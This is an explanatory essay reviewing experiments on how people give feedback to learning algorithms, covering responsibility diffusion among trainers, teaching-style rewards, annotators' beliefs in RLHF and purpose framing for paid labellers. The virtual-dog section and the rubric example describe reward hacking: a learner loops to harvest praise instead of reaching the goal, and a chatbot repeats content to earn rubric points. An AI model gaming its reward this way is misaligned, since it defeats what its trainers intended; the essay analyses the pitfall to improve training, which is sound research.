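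To separate the effect of incentives from that of responsibility, the experiment also had some dictators train an algorithm for another pair. These dictators could not affect their own payoff in the 31st game, but they had complete control over what the algorithm learned. They should have behaved like the dictators who were one of 100 trainers if incentives drove the result, and like the sole trainers if responsibility did. They chose selfishly in 68.5% of the conflict games, close to the sole trainers' 66.0% (p = 0.69).

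That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks because, with about 30 people in each condition, the true difference could be as large as 15 points, enough to account for the whole effect of sharing. It is more useful to compare the dictators who trained an algorithm for another pair with those who were one of 100. Neither group had much to gain from what the algorithm learned, but only those in the first were fully responsible for it. The reported means and standard errors give a difference of 12 points, with a p-value of about 0.04. This supports the responsibility explanation, but a larger experiment could easily change the result.

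Economics students, who tended to choose more selfishly, also made up a smaller share of participants in the sole-trainer condition (34%) than in the two shared conditions (about half). When Klockmann and colleagues adjusted for this and other participant characteristics, the effect across all 30 games of having 99 co-trainers fell from 8.9 points to 6.5, and the effect of having one fell from 7.0 to 5.9. Both effects remained significant only at the 10% level.

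Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval published the study in the European Economic Review in 2025 as *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*. The figures above come from the working paper, which reached the same conclusion, that sharing the training weakened people's sense of responsibility and gave them an excuse to be selfish. The new title is more exact, since the experiment measured how people divide money rather than their ethics in general.

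### More selfish than what?

Dictators who shared the training with others had less influence over the algorithm, but the same influence over the first 30 games. In every condition, each of those choices had a 1 in 30 chance of alone determining a real partner's pay. A dictator who was one of 100 trainers and chose 940 points for themselves and 150 for their partner was therefore as responsible for that division as a sole trainer making the same choice.

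So the prospect of training the algorithm must have affected how people treated their partners in the first 30 games. Sole trainers may have been more generous than usual because they were setting an example, or having co-trainers may have made people more selfish than usual. The experiment had no condition without an algorithm, so it can't show which group behaved differently from usual.

Sole trainers had a positive α, meaning that they gave some weight to the receiver's money even when the receiver was already ahead, which Klockmann and colleagues describe as unusual. The dictators who shared the training had a slightly negative α, which looks more like ordinary play. This hints that full responsibility for an algorithm makes people unusually generous, and that sharing the responsibility returns them to normal. That would fit with Treiman and colleagues' finding that people bargain more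 fairly when they know they are training an AI.

It would also make dilution less worrying for developers who want to learn people's everyday preferences, because annotators who feel that they hardly count might show those preferences more accurately. Developers who rely on annotators to be conscientious would have more reason to worry.

### Training an algorithm that affects future participants

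A sense of responsibility might also depend on who bears the consequences. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used the same 30 games. Every dictator was still the only trainer of the algorithm that decided for their own pair, but the conditions differed in what else the training would affect. The baseline condition used the same 34 sole trainers as the pivotality study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

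In three of the other conditions, the dictator's choices also supplied half the training data for an algorithm that would decide for a future pair. In one, dictators were told only that. In another, they would also receive half of what the algorithm paid the future dictator. In the third, there was a 50% chance that they would instead receive half of what it paid the future receiver, so an algorithm that favored the future dictator could reduce their earnings. The last condition had no future pair, but the dictator and receiver had a 50% chance of swapping their own payments from the 31st game.

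| What the dictator faced | Dictators | Selfish choices, all 30 games | Selfish choices, 18 conflict games | Seconds per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 11.4 |
| Effect on a future pair | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% | 11.9 |
| Effect on a future pair, plus a share of the future dictator's payment | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% | 9.9 |
| Effect on a future pair, plus a share of either player's payment | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% | 13.9 |
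| Possible swap within the dictator's own pair | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% | 12.3 |

Telling dictators that their data would affect future strangers had no detectable effect on their generosity. They became much more generous only when they might themselves receive part of the future receiver's payment. In the conflict games, that possibility cut the share of selfish choices from 73% to 48% (p < 0.001).

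Some of that could be hedging, because dictators who might be paid the receiver's money have a reason to leave the receiver some. Klockmann and colleagues worked out what someone who cared only about their own expected earnings would do. When the dictator might share in the future receiver's payment, the receiver's side makes up only 10% of the dictator's expected earnings, and a selfish person would take the selfish option in 80% of games. When the swap is within the dictator's own pair, the receiver's side makes up 25%, and a selfish person would take that option in 70% of games. Real dictators took the selfish option 59% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second, so they were more generous when they had less financial reason to be.

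Klockmann and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Uncertainty about their own position may have led dictators to consider everyone the algorithm would affect. The researchers also raise the possibility that anxious people exaggerated the risk of ending up with the smaller payment. The direct comparison between the two conditions with a possible switch is fragile, however. It was significant in the conflict games (p = 0.039) but not across all games (p = 0.081), and it weakened further when the researchers corrected for testing several differences at once.

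A difference in control groups may explain why the dictators in Frankfurt did not respond to future strangers, while Treiman and colleagues' participants gave up money to train an AI that only other people would meet. Treiman's control group was not told about any training, whereas every dictator in Frankfurt knew that they were training an algorithm that would pay a real partner. Someone who already feels responsible for that partner may not feel much more responsible after learning about a second pair.

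Decision time is the closest this study comes to measuring care, though Klockmann and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance. After subtracting a compulsory three-second wait, dictators who shared only in the future dictator's payment took about 7 seconds per choice, and those who might share in the receiver's payment took about 11. Knowing that the data would also affect a future pair had no clear effect on time compared with the baseline (p = 0.55). Longer times don't necessarily mean closer reading, since people also take longer when they are torn between two options.

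### Sharing responsibility without an algorithm

People can use the same excuse when no machine is learning from them. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people €10 each if they agreed to the killing of laboratory mice. Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, and all eight mice were killed if even one person took the money. In these groups 58.6% took it (p = 0.04), and every mouse died. People who thought their own refusal was unlikely to save the mice were more willing to take the money.

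Several dictator-game experiments had similar results. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) cites one in which dictators gave away 27.8% of the money when they decided alone, 11.6% with two dictators and 8.8% with three. Most of the drop came from adding the second dictator, which resembles Klockmann and colleagues' finding that one co-trainer mattered as much as 99.

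Kirchkamp and Strobel's own experiment compared sharing a decision with a person to sharing it with a machine. A dictator could choose five units of money for everyone, or six for the decision-makers and one for the receiver. The unequal division went ahead only if a second decision-maker chose it too. The second decision-maker was another person for some dictators and, for others, a computer that chose the unequal division as often as people had in earlier sessions. Dictators reported similar levels of responsibility and guilt in both cases, and the slight difference in their choices could easily be due to chance.

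*Voting and (im)moral behavior* (Hansson, Persson and Tinghög, 2022) found no evidence that voting made people less moral, unlike studies in which groups behaved worse. In three experiments, 1,983 participants decided whether to take money from a charity, either individually or in a referendum. If anything, voting made them more moral.

This matters because annotation is more like a vote than like the mouse experiment. In that experiment, one person's greed was enough to kill eight mice, so everyone could tell themselves that somebody else would do it anyway. A reward model is fitted to the balance of many labels, so one careless annotator doesn't determine the result. Klockmann and colleagues' random forest was also trained on pooled choices, and pooling did increase selfishness, but their experiment had 127 dictators, while Hansson and colleagues had more than fifteen times as many participants.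 It is plausible, but far from settled, that large projects make annotators feel less responsible.

### Would a human reader make a difference?

If dilution affects annotators, it would probably also affect contributors to a large project for human readers. Falk and colleagues found the effect without any algorithm, and Kirchkamp and Strobel found little difference between sharing a decision with a person and sharing it with a computer. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, though, the computer made the decision alongside the dictator rather than learning from the dictator.

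A human audience might preserve people's sense of responsibility better for written criticism than for simple comparisons. An editor who reads ten thousand comments on a chatbot's style might rewrite its style guide because of a single good one, and each contributor can hope to have written it. Someone who only chooses between letter A and letter B can't hope for that influence, because their choice will just be added to a total, whether by an editor or an algorithm.

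Researchers could test this by replacing the random forest with a person. In one condition, the person would study 30 choices by a single dictator before making the 31st, and in another they would study the choices of 100 dictators. Two matching conditions would use the algorithm. If going from one dictator to 100 increased selfishness equally for the person and the algorithm, the increase would be due to the number of dictators rather than the machine.

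People who know that a machine will use their feedback often also know that they are one of many, because AI training projects often pool far more people's work than a human reader could get through. The effects of these two beliefs are easy to confuse without an experiment that separates them.

### One rater among thousands

Everyone in the pivotality study knew they were training an algorithm, so that knowledge can't explain the differences between conditions. The study also measured generosity rather than accuracy, and a dictator who keeps the extra €1.40 may have read the numbers correctly and reported their true preference.

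The result applies to annotation only if skimming is seen as the selfish option, one that saves the annotator time but gives strangers a slightly worse chatbot. The comparison is reasonable, since at least one contractor has doubted that his ratings mattered and people often make less effort in groups. But a dictator can see exactly how much a partner loses, while an annotator who skims a cover letter may never think that anyone loses anything.

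A small share of the training data can still have a large effect if the algorithm serves many people. In the pivotality study, an algorithm with 100 trainers made only one decision for the dictator's pair, but a chatbot with more annotators may also have more users. If one label is a millionth of the data for a chatbot that answers 100 million people, it has, on average, as much influence as sole control over an answer to 100 people. The annotator could feel negligible after considering the share, or quite important after considering the number of users. Participants in the experiment were told their share, but the algorithms never paid more than two pairs, so the results can't show which feeling would be stronger when millions of people are affected.

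In some newer annotation work, each person's choices count for much more. A lawyer who writes a rubric for scoring thousands of answers is closer to a sole trainer than to one of 100 trainers. If a sense of responsibility improves feedback, experts who write rubrics should take more care than people who supply single labels. But in the pivotality study, having one co-trainer was enough to remove the extra generosity, so even a lawyer who shares the job with one colleague might feel less responsible.

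Klockmann and colleagues recommend that companies remind employees that each decision matters, even when an algorithm learns from many people's combined decisions. They did not test such reminders, but in their intergenerational study, simply telling people that their choices would affect others did not make them more generous.

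## Experiments on rating and rewarding a system that learns

Suppose a chatbot that usually invents qualifications writes a dull but honest cover letter. One annotator gives it three out of five because the letter is mediocre. Another gives it five to teach the chatbot to write honest letters more often. A training method that treats every rating as a judgment of quality will overestimate how much the second annotator likes the letter.

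The bargaining players gave up money when they rejected unfair offers in order to teach an AI, but people who teach through ratings give up nothing extra. Experiments with virtual dogs, simulated cars and a music player show that people often use their feedback to teach, and that common learning algorithms can learn the wrong thing from it.

### Praise for walking towards the house

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine squares. Each dog was supposed to learn to walk from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right by going up two squares and then right two, avoiding the garden that covered the other four squares. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise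 (0.5) to a few treats (1).

Imagine a teacher who praises every correct step, scolds every wrong one and gives treats for entering the house. A dog that goes straight there collects 0.5 three times and then 1, for a total of 2.5, and the day's training ends. A dog that turns into the garden just before the house can do better:

| Step | Feedback | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up | +0.5 | 0.5 |
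| Up | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down, into the garden | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Down, still in the garden | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left, out of the garden and back to the start | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it started, with a net reward of 1. Three loops give it 3, already more than the direct route, and it can keep going round. If the day has no time limit, an algorithm that maximises its total reward and values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones will never enter the house.

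A learner that treats the same feedback as a message reaches the opposite conclusion. Ho and colleagues describe such a learner with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the learner initially thinks the teacher is equally likely to want the house or the loop, and that teachers give the right signal 90% of the time. A teacher with either goal would probably praise the other four steps, so only the two steps down help the learner tell the goals apart. A teacher who wants the dog in the house is nine times more likely to scold each of those steps than one who wants the loop. After two scoldings, the odds are 81 to 1 in favor of the house.

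Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would have let the dog gain a net reward by repeating at least one loop. Ho and colleagues based this result partly on people's judgements of whether a dog would accept a given mix of scolding and praise, so it doesn't depend entirely on the numbers attached to the slider.

In that experiment, a different dog took each step, so nobody saw a dog exploit the praise. Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 180 people in each, in which participants trained an algorithm that learned from their feedback. The algorithms that treated feedback as messages learned the whole task. Those that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but often kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house. People did not cut their praise for these algorithms any more than for the ones that were learning properly. In one experiment, they even gave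 more praise to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

All of those algorithms could learn the task in simulations, from a teacher that gave a large reward only for reaching the house and punished wrong turns. With human teachers, the algorithms that were better at maximising reward tended to be worse at learning what the teacher wanted.

This exact failure is unlikely when an annotator compares two finished letters, because the chatbot can't repeat a step to get credit for it again. But a rubric can recreate the problem if, to encourage a good habit, an expert awards a point every time a letter mentions relevant experience. A chatbot can then earn ten points by mentioning the same job ten times.

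The habit doesn't seem to be specific to machines or animals. In one of the three experiments, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without getting mud on the carpet. People taught him in much the same way. They knew that Alex, like the dogs, wasn't real, but the result gives no reason to think that people teach this way only because the learner is a machine.

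### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

People also give different feedback for the same action depending on what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues told participants that their virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal, and showed them examples. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but was longer than necessary.

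On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the first step of that route 9.8 on average if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The step was identical in all three cases, so the ratings can't depend only on how good it was. People seem to have been judging whether the dog was improving.

Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves in this way, the advantage:

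A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the total expected reward if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V is the expected reward if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose an honest but dull cover letter is worth 6, a letter with invented experience 2, and an excellent letter 9. If a chatbot nearly always invents experience, the dull letter's advantage is about 6 − 2 = 4. Once the chatbot nearly always writes excellent letters, that advantage falls to about 6 − 9 = −3. A teacher who follows this rule will therefore praise the dull letter at first and punish it later, even though their standards haven't changed.

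The result could also come from contrast rather than deliberate teaching. An average essay looks better after a pile of terrible ones, even to a marker who has no interest in improving anyone. Everyone in the experiment was training a dog, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A group that only judged the dog's steps, knowing the dog would never receive the scores, would have helped.

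MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the system's current behaviour. One of the researchers used it to teach a small robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. They compared it with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats feedback as a sample of a fixed reward. In one test, the trainer gave TAMER many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove off, because the single reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still.

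*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to deep learning. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that COACH can learn poorly from three types of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

The comparisons that chatbot developers collect avoid part of the problem. If an annotator judges two answers to the same request by their advantages, the difference is (QA − V) − (QB − V) = QA − QB, so the chatbot's usual performance, V, cancels out. But Q also includes whatever the learner does next, so when an action only begins a longer task, a comparison can still depend on how competent the annotator thinks the learner is.

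### Beliefs about what the learner can do

Suppose an annotator is comparing two routes for a self-driving car. The safe route is worth 0. The short one runs along a cliff and is worth 10 if the car handles the next stretch well and −10 if it doesn't. If the chance of failure is p, the short route is worth 10 − 20p on average. An annotator who thinks p is 0.2 values it at 6 and prefers it. If the trained car actually fails 70% of the time, the short route is worth −4, and the annotator has taught the car to take the worse route.

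In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect preferences. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group.

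Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). The delta means that, if one person were picked at random from each group, the probability that the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that they would be the less cautious one. The result is somewhat fragile, because neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis counted only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

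Dandekar and colleagues told all three groups that their preferences would improve a self-driving car. They chose this wording because they expected it to make people think less about the clips themselves and more about how a learner would behave. That expectation is very close to the idea that knowing about training changes feedback, but they didn't test it, because no group simply rated the driving.

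They also simulated the effect of mistaken beliefs on a grid with cliffs. An agent that never moved at random earned an average of 7.92 when the simulated labels were based on that fact, but only 3.47 when they were based on the belief that it would move at random half the time. However, for an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, labels based on the mistaken belief that it never did so produced a better result (3.11) than labels based on an accurate belief (1.47).

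Mistaken beliefs about the world can have a similar effect. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, had 211 people, mostly students, help plan an elf's route past a series of holes. They told some that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. Those who thought it was slippery favoured longer detours, whether they were choosing between routes, correcting a route or blocking one to force a new plan. The reported coefficients imply a shift of roughly one standard deviation. People's estimates of the risk of slipping accounted for between a third and a little over half of that shift, and some of the rest may have come from people doing what the message seemed to recommend. An algorithm that assumed everyone knew the ground was stable would wrongly infer that these people preferred longer routes for their own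 sake.

### Listeners who train a music player

Neither of these experiments varied what people thought would happen to their feedback. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) came closer in a slightly older study of recommendation algorithms, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed data from 657 of them. They told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study would learn what music the general population likes.

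Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose songs at random throughout, so there was no systematic reason for one group to enjoy them more than another.

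| What people expected | Compared with | Change in behaviour per session |
|---|---|---|
| Personal recommendations | Learning about the general population | 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within five seconds, 6.9 more clicks on other controls, less time per song |
| Attention to likes and dislikes | No new information | 2.9 more likes and dislikes |
| Attention to listening time | No new information | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes, no clear change in average time per song |

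People who thought likes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. Others said that on their own apps they ignored songs they enjoyed so that the algorithm wouldn't recommend too many similar ones. A system that treated likes as opinions would overestimate how much the first participant liked the song and underestimate how much the others liked the songs they ignored.

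A demand effect could explain some of this, since people who are told that an algorithm will watch their likes may take that as a request for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people also changed behaviour that nobody had mentioned, such as how often they used the other controls.

Annotators resemble the listeners who were helping to learn about the general population, because they rarely benefit personally from a better model. Those listeners were less active than the ones expecting recommendations. But Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that expecting recommendations changed the effect of learning which signals counted. Annotators may therefore adapt their feedback to whatever they think the algorithm uses, even when they have nothing personal to gain.

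Chatbot users who press a thumbs-up button have much less information about how their feedback will be used. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), based partly on tests with eBay users, found that requests for feedback often left the benefit to the user vague or did not mention one. One user might take "your feedback will help improve the model" to mean that they are training their own assistant, while another might think they are filling in a customer survey, so identical clicks could mean different things.

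### What a training method would have to model

Feedback meant as teaching can contain more information than an opinion. The Blink-182 listener was telling the algorithm about a whole genre, and someone who praises a bad dog's first decent step is telling it which way to improve. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus doing* that people also perform a task differently when they are trying to teach it.

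To use this information, a training method would need a model of the teacher as well as of the task. It would have to estimate what the person wants the system to do, what they think it does now and is capable of, and which of their actions they think it learns from. It would also have to work out what each person's signals mean. In Ho and colleagues' first dog experiment, 15 of the 39 participants broadly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, while 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even a step backwards. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that account for the trainer's strategy, including the use of silence as a signal. *Teaching is a Process* (2026), a study of how people teach robots, also treats holding back as a deliberate choice, which a teacher might make to encourage independence or test what the robot has learned.

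Developers can rarely infer the reason for a label from the label itself. An annotator might prefer cautious driving because they like caution or because they expect the car to be clumsy, and collecting more labels of the same sort won't help a developer distinguish the two. Dandekar and colleagues suggest making annotators' beliefs about the system more accurate by telling them about its limitations or regularly showing them how the latest version behaves.

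Developers can also try to make people's answers fit the algorithm. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether teaching people or rewording the question would bring their preferences closer to what an algorithm assumes. One rewording brought answers closer to a model in which people add up the rewards they can see. Another was meant to make people judge how far each action fell short of the best one available. In a test where actions had uncertain outcomes, it made their answers fit that model less well.

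A simpler check would be to ask one sample of annotators which cover letter they would rather receive, and a similar sample which one a chatbot should learn to write. If the two samples mostly choose the same letters, a method that treats labels as plain opinions should do little harm. Where they differ, the developer would at least know which kinds of request lead annotators to use ratings to teach the chatbot rather than to report their own preferences.

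## Field experiments on telling workers what their labels are for

If annotators are careless because their labels seem to serve no purpose, a developer could tell them what the labels are for. Economists have tested this approach by varying what they told paid workers about how the work would be used, while keeping the task and pay the same. Some of the tasks had right answers, unlike a choice between two cover letters, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as output. Workers generally did more when they thought the work was useful, but the effect on accuracy was less consistent. None of the experiments gave AI training as the purpose.

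### Marking cells on Mechanical Turk

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for short tasks. The job looked ordinary, and the workers did not know they were in an experiment. They were asked to click the centre of all 90 cells in each image, which took about five minutes per image.

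Each worker was randomly assigned one of three versions of the job. In the first, the narrator of the training video thanked workers for helping to identify tumour cells and explained that cancer researchers had more images than they could label themselves. The second gave the same instructions but no purpose, and called the cells "objects of interest". The third was the same as the second, but with a warning that the labels would not be saved.

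Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the second, and so on down to 2 cents for the ninth and every image after it. Nine images earned them 54 cents in total. They could stop after any image and collect their money. Because the rate fell, workers who continued for longer showed that they would work for less. The most persistent worker spent 2 hours and 35 minutes labelling 77 images, which at these rates earned $1.90.

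To measure accuracy, Chandler and Kapelner recorded the position of every click and counted how many of the 90 cells had a click within two pixels of the centre, and how many had one within five. The instructions stressed that workers should click as close to the centre as possible, but workers did not know that the software could measure this.

| What workers heard | Workers | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels |
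|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels help cancer researchers | 845 | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| No purpose | 798 | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% |
| Nobody will save the labels | 828 | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% |

The medical purpose made people more likely to start work and raised the share who labelled at least five images by 8.5 percentage points (p < 0.001), an increase of nearly a quarter. It had little effect on accuracy. The warning did not clearly reduce the number of images people labelled, but in the main analysis it lowered the share of cells marked within two pixels by 7.2 percentage points (p < 0.001), or six or seven cells per image, compared with the group that heard no purpose.

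The 7.2-point fall is about twice the gap in the table because the table gives equal weight to each worker, while the main analysis gives equal weight to each image. The gap must therefore have been widest among workers who labelled many images. The larger figure is more relevant to a developer because these workers supply most of the data.

Chandler and Kapelner could measure accuracy only for people who labelled something, and fewer people did so after the warning. They presume that those who left would have done poor work, in which case the true fall in accuracy was larger. But the people who refuse to do pointless work might be the most conscientious, in which case their leaving would explain part of the fall. It can't explain all of it. The warned group had about 5% fewer labellers than it would have had if people had taken part at the same rate as in the no-purpose group. If those missing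 people had stayed and marked every cell perfectly, the warned group's average would have risen from 61.4% to about 63.4%, still below the no-purpose group's 65.1%.

### Pointless or just unchecked?

Workers who heard that nobody would save their labels could infer both that nobody would use them and that nobody would check them. They also knew they would be paid regardless, whereas employers on the site can normally penalise bad work. Chandler and Kapelner attribute the fall in accuracy to the lack of checking.

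Their follow-up survey supports that explanation. On a five-point scale, workers rated the meaningfulness of the job at an average of 4.37 if they had heard about cancer research, 3.54 if they had heard no purpose, and 3.44 if they had received the warning. The last two ratings did not differ significantly, even though the warned workers were less accurate. This may be because the warning gave them some purpose by explaining that the employer was testing its system. The survey also missed everyone who had left, perhaps including those who minded most.

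Developers do save annotators' labels, and they often check them. If the warned workers were careless because nobody would check their labels, the result has little bearing on annotators who know their work will train a machine but expect a reviewer to look at it. If they were careless because the work seemed pointless, the result applies only to annotators who think training a machine is pointless.

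The medical version also included more than a statement of purpose. Workers were thanked and asked for help, heard words such as "tumour" and "cells" 16 times before they began, and saw a photograph of a researcher between images. Some may have kept going because the employer seemed grateful.

Annotators like Katya, who never learned what her project was for, most resemble the group that wasn't given a purpose. Those workers were less likely to keep going than those who thought they were helping cancer researchers, but they labeled each image nearly as accurately. One of them had guessed that the objects were cells and found that "kind of interesting". People who get no explanation may invent one, as Ernest did when he assumed that his audio work would help a chatbot hold a conversation.

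### Acknowledged, ignored or shredded

Chandler and Kapelner did not tell any workers that the employer would keep their labels but never look at them. An earlier laboratory experiment, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec's *Man's search for meaning* (2008), included a group in roughly that position. It gave 104 MIT students sheets of random letters and asked them to find ten pairs of adjacent s's. The first sheet paid 55 cents, each later sheet paid 5 cents less than the one before, and students could stop whenever they chose.

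One group wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter examined each sheet and filed it in a folder. A second group left their names off, and the experimenter put each sheet on a tall pile without looking at it. The experimenter fed each of the third group's sheets straight into a shredder.

Students completed 9.03 sheets on average when the experimenter acknowledged their work, 6.77 when the experimenter ignored it and 6.34 when the experimenter shredded it. Ignoring the work clearly lowered output (p < 0.001), by about five-sixths as much as shredding it did, and the difference between ignoring and shredding could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

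This result is less encouraging for developers than the cell-marking result. The students knew that somebody might later use the sheets on the pile, but this possibility did little to keep them working. An annotator whose labels are added to millions of others without any response may feel much the same.

The ignored students could have handed in half-finished sheets for full pay, but Ariely and colleagues checked the pile afterwards and found no cheating. (They could not check the shredded sheets.) The students seem to have responded to being ignored by stopping sooner, but they still did the work properly until then. Annotators who can choose their hours might do the same, in which case the developer would get fewer labels of the same quality.

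People on a fixed shift don't have that option. For *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*, Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2014) hired 413 students in Hangzhou to type survey answers into a database for two hours. They told some students that an important project needed the data before the analysis could begin, and others that the data had already been entered and the analysis was under way, but one researcher wanted it entered again. The assistant's manner suggested that she thought entering it again made no sense.

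Students who thought the project needed the data did about 14% more work than those who thought it didn't. In the second group, paying a small amount for each survey raised output by 8%, and promising a smiley button to the person who entered the most raised it by 19%. The button made no difference to students who already thought the data was needed. Kosfeld and colleagues first took this to mean that purpose and recognition both work by improving how people look to themselves and others. In the published version, *The effects of financial and recognition incentives across work contexts* (2017), they conclude more cautiously that the two may work in the same way.

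If the original explanation is right, whether annotators can be proud of supplying the labels may matter more than whether a person or a machine uses them. But a bored assistant is discouraging in any job, and the experiment can't separate the effect of her manner from the effect of the labels' purpose.

### When a purpose improves accuracy

Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues (2011), in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, varied purpose and pay in the same experiment. Online workers looked for malaria parasites in images of blood, some for a non-profit health organisation and others for a drug company. Workers were more accurate when the task was presented as a way of helping others. Higher pay attracted more work but did not improve accuracy. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, a 2025 position paper, similarly argues that raising pay will not fix the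 quality of AI training data unless people also have their own reasons to contribute.

In one respect, the parasite experiment is closer to AI training than the discarded-labels experiment, because both employers in it had a use for the work. Its workers differed in whom they thought they were helping. An annotator who believes the labels mainly enrich a company might therefore be less accurate than one who believes they help patients, even if an algorithm learns from the labels in both cases.

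Volunteers can respond differently from paid workers. Lyons and Zhang (2018), in *Research as Leisure*, ran an experiment on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify images and other data for scientists. They invited randomly chosen members to one of three versions of a project page. One emphasised the scientific results the work could lead to, another the labour it would save the researchers, and the third neither.

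Both messages led volunteers to classify fewer items each, but more accurately. After weighting the classifications by accuracy, Lyons and Zhang found no significant difference between the pages in how much each person contributed. By contrast, telling Mechanical Turk workers about the medical purpose increased their output and barely changed their accuracy.

This is partly because the messages changed who took part. The page about saving labour, for example, attracted people who were less active on the site and less likely to have worked in science. Accuracy might therefore have improved because the people suited the task better, rather than because anyone tried harder.

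Lyons and Zhang also argue that information about a task's value can raise or lower effort, depending on what people believed beforehand. Visitors to a science website probably assume that the work is worthwhile, and the details may disappoint them. A Mechanical Turk worker clicking on "objects of interest" has no such expectations. By the same reasoning, telling annotators that a machine will learn from their labels might encourage those who thought the labels would go unused and discourage those who had pictured a doctor reading them.

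### A purpose also tells people how to judge

Annotators have a more practical reason to want to know what their work is for, since it may help them answer confusing questions. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers, many of whom said that tasks involving sentiment or subjective ratings confused them. When asked what further information would help with such questions, 69.1% wanted to know the purpose and 34.9% wanted to know which platform would use the answers.

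The purpose of the labels can change the right answer, so workers who are told the purpose may answer differently for reasons unrelated to effort. For example, a careful annotator asked whether the message "you're dead next round" is threatening might say yes if the labels are for a filter on a school's homework forum and no if they are for a filter on a gaming site.

Chandler and Kapelner could treat a change in accuracy as a change in care, because the centre of a cell is the same whether cancer researchers will use the label or nobody will. The same inference doesn't work for preference labels, because annotators who choose different cover letters after hearing that a chatbot will learn from their choices may have changed their standard rather than become less careful.

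### Where training an AI would fall

Annotators who know that a machine will learn from their labels know that the labels have a use, unlike the workers whom Chandler and Kapelner warned that their work would be discarded. But that use may be vague, distant or unwelcome, unlike helping to identify tumour cells. The experiments show that what employers say about the use of work can change its quality. They don't show whether saying "a machine will learn from this" has an effect closer to that of giving a valued purpose, giving no purpose or warning that the work will be discarded.

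The effect probably depends on what the machine is for. A developer could use the clicks on tumour cells to train a program that finds tumours. Workers might find that purpose as inspiring as helping researchers directly, or more so, because the program could help patients for years. An AI that writes advertisements would probably inspire fewer people. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that some annotators see the purpose of their work as a threat to their own jobs.

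A new version of the cell-marking experiment could vary whether a machine uses the work while keeping the purpose equally valuable. One group would hear that cancer researchers will use the marked images to count cells by hand, and another that a program will learn from the images to count cells for the same researchers. A third could hear only that a program will learn from the images. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of knowing that a machine will use the work, and comparing the second and third would show how much it helps to tell people what the machine is for.

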